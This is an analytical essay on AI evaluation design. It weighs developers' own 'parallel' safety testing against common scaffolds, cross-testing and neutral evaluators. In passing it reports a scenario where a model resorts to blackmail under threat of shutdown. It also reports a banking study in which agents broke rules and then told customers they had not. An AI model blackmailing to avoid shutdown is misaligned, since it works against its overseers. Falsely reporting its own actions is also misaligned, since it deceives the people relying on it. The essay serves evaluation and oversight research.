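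However, a developer's own product isn't always the best one for its model. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex on all four kinds of medical task, though two of the differences were tiny. Outsiders can also learn to elicit a model's abilities, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide partly to teach them. Developers already know how to do this but may lack the motive, since a company has little reason to look for a prompt that raises its model's score on a hacking test if a high score would delay the release.

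Supporters of separate testing can also argue that different methods catch different faults. Bowman and colleagues thought that no single team could explore every useful idea for a test. If each of two developers' tests has an independent 60% chance of catching a certain fault, running both on a model gives an 84% chance of catching it (1 − 0.4²). But in parallel testing, each developer runs only its own test on its own model, so the chance stays at 60%. The industry may still benefit, because one company's discovery can prompt others to look for the same fault. However, OpenAI learned from the unfamiliar Anthropic scenarios it praised in 2025 because Anthropic had run them on OpenAI's models.

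A single common test would also give every developer the same target. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar warn that a measure stops being informative once people aim for it. They also say that some researchers write tests that make their own models look better, which is a problem for separate testing. A developer can score well more easily when it controls both the training and the test than when a neutral tester keeps the questions secret.

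Parallel testing requires less disclosure than direct cross-testing because no rival has to see the model or the tests. Its advantage over a neutral tester is smaller, since a neutral tester can be bound by contract or work through a secure enclave.

A developer doesn't need a comparison to prove that a fault exists. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes how Anthropic's researchers built their blackmail scenario by closing off the model's harmless options one at a time. The result proves that the model can resort to blackmail in those circumstances. The UK's AI Security Institute has criticised many such tests for lacking control conditions. A developer needs a control to learn why the model misbehaved, but it can run one with its own tools, for example by repeating the scenario without the threat of shutdown.

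A clean result is much weaker evidence. A model that behaves well in 300 independent attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 roughly 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to the scenario tested, which the developer chooses under parallel testing.

### The case against parallel testing

When developers choose their own tests, even scores on a well-known benchmark can be hard to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an article by someone who worked on OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, reports that OpenAI published results on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while Anthropic's later models ran on all 500. A model that solved 382 of the 477 would score 80.1%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 76.4% to 81.0%, depending on how it did on the other 23.

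*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. For scaffolds, this supports the defense of parallel testing that differences between models usually matter more than differences between tools. But the models ranged from weak to strong, and leading models are much closer in performance. The calculation also assumed that each scaffold affects every model equally, so it did not measure how well particular scaffolds suit particular models.

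In the same analysis, about 75% of the variation in scores came from differences between benchmarks, which is a bigger problem for parallel testing. Hardy and colleagues found something similar in pooled results from agent tests, where lasting differences between models explained only about 3% of the variation and task difficulty explained about a third. A developer can therefore change its score far more by choosing easier tasks than by choosing a different scaffold. The Harbor result supports letting developers use their own scaffolds on a common set of tasks, but it doesn't justify letting them choose the tasks.

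Separate tests might still show very large gaps despite these problems. If one developer's model failed 60% of the time and a rival's failed 5% of the time on similar tests, most readers would reasonably conclude that the first model was less safe. To be confident, they would need to know that the two tests were about equally hard. A reference model run on both tests could provide rough evidence of that.

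Separate testing is also a poor guide to products that combine several developers' models. Suppose A's model writes software with a security flaw in 10% of cases, and B's model reviews it. In B's tests, the reviewer misses 20% of flaws, so a customer might expect 2% of the software to contain an undetected flaw. But if B tested the reviewer only on code by B's models, and the reviewer misses 60% of the flaws that A's model tends to make, the true figure is 6%, and neither developer's tests would reveal it.

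Huyut's banking study shows that a reviewer's value depends on the kind of mistake. Adding a second copy of the same model as a reviewer raised the share of correct decisions about unauthorised payments from 68.8% to 87.5%. It made no difference to decisions about cancelling a loan within 14 days, plausibly because the reviewer miscounted the days in the same way. A reviewer from another developer might have caught those errors or introduced new ones, and finding out would require testing the two models together.

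Common tools are not automatically neutral, as defenders of parallel testing point out. That is a good reason to use more than one common scaffold and to check the transcripts, but it doesn't make scores from unrelated tests any easier to compare.

### Which uses need common tools?

Parallel testing works well for **finding faults**, because the developer can test unfinished models every day with full access to their reasoning and internals. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A common test by a neutral tester shortly before release would come too late in such cases. Outside evaluators are still useful, because they may think of faults that the developer would not look for.

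Parallel testing is also adequate for **checking a developer's own threshold**, provided the developer set the threshold for the same test and hasn't changed the tools since. The second condition is easy to break. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a planning tool, then used all 500 tasks without that tool for Claude 4, and later switched reasoning from off to on. A developer can account for such changes by running its previous model under the new tools as a reference model. An outsider should check the work, since the developer chose the test and the threshold and benefits from a pass.

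Comparing developers requires common tools or a good substitute for them. The tasks and grader should be the same for every model. It is better to test each model with two scaffolds, one common and one chosen by its developer, because Liu and colleagues' results would have been misleading with either alone. Companies might accept this without a law. Carmakers at first attacked Euro NCAP, which has published standard crash-test ratings since 1997, and claimed that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has updated its tests several times and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable. AI evaluators could do the same whenever they replace their questions.

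Parallel testing fails most clearly at **setting a legal limit**. Suppose a law allowed a failure rate of at most 15% and let developers use their own tools. In the original example, A would fail with 20% and B would pass with 14%, although A's model is safer. A could then switch to B's tools and pass with 8% without making its model safer. The law would have to specify the test as well as the limit, because both models fail under A's tools and both pass under B's.

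It would also have to specify the scaffold. *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports that the same model can fall for attacks more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. A regulator could test each model in a common scaffold and in the one that customers use, then apply the limit to the worse result. Using both also reduces the risk that a poor scaffold hides dangerous abilities such as hacking. Before penalising a developer for unsafe behaviour, the regulator should read the transcripts, in case the model failed only because it could not use the tools.

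To investigate an incident, investigators first have to reproduce the original scaffold, settings and safeguards, because a common test might miss the combination that caused the problem. Once they can reproduce the problem, they can put another developer's model in the same scaffold. If that model does the same thing, the scaffold is a more likely cause, and other companies may need to check their own products.

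If the incident involved several developers' models, investigators also need records in a common format that show what each agent did as well as what it wrote. In Huyut's exploratory analysis, 26% of the rule violations came with a message telling the customer that the assistant had not taken the forbidden action. Suppose one company's agent asks another's to make a payment, and the second agent makes it but reports that it didn't. Investigators with only the first company's records would have reason to think no payment was made.

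### Can developers combine the two approaches?

Most of the benefits of parallel testing are compatible with common tools. Take six developers with one model each. The designs differ in how many pairings of a model with a set of tools somebody has to test:

| Design | Pairings | Does it deal with tool effects? | Does it detect poor fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel testing | 6 | No | No |
| Parallel testing with a reference model | 12 | Yes, if the tests are similar | No |
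| Common core plus each developer's own tests | 12 | Yes, in the core | Only with a second scaffold |
| Full cross-testing | 36 | Yes | Yes |

A common core is a small set of tests run on every model, alongside any other tests each developer chooses to run. Developers would keep the variety and the expert elicitation, and outsiders would have at least some comparable results. The article on evaluation reform proposes a version in which an outside auditor tests the model with both a standard set-up and the company's preferred one, then publishes both results. A large difference would show that the choice of tools matters for that model.

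*HarnessSafe* (2026) shows that the core can include finished products. It ran the same 328-case safety test on seven combinations of a model and a scaffold, including Codex and Claude Code with their own developers' models, to compare the safety of whole products. It then kept Claude Code fixed and changed the model, to see how much the model matters within one product. Some products lacked features that certain cases needed, so their scores are not directly comparable with the rest. A common core should therefore rely on features that all the products have, even if this leaves out some risks.

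Cross-testing reveals the most about how well each model suits each set of tools. In the example where B fails 32% of the time under A's tools, B trails A by 12 points under A's tools and by 6 under B's. The 6-point difference between those gaps shows that the models respond differently to the tools, but not which pairing is unusual. A's tools might suit B badly, or B's tools might suit B especially well, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find out.

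But cross-testing quickly becomes expensive as the number of developers grows. With six developers, 30 of the 36 pairings put one company's tools on another company's model, and each may need a contract and some new code. A cheaper design would test each set of tools on its developer's own model, on the reference model and on one rival's model picked at random. That makes 18 pairings instead of 36, and because the rival is picked at random, no developer could prepare its tools to put a particular rival at a disadvantage.

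A single outside evaluator could run all of these tests. Rivals would not need to deal with each other directly, and the same staff would set up every model. The article on evaluation reform suggests that companies could give their private tests to the evaluator, which would keep them secret and run them on many models. But the evaluator must also run each developer's tools on other developers' models. If it ran A's tools only on A's model and B's only on B's, it would be more trustworthy than the developers but would still report 20% and 14%, and B's model would still look safer.

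For regular use, the common core seems the most useful option for the work involved. It tests every model with two scaffolds and runs a reference model through each developer's private tests. The reference model adds only one pairing per developer and would give outsiders a rough idea of how hard those private tests are. Cross-testing is better as an occasional check, especially when the models rank differently under the two scaffolds.
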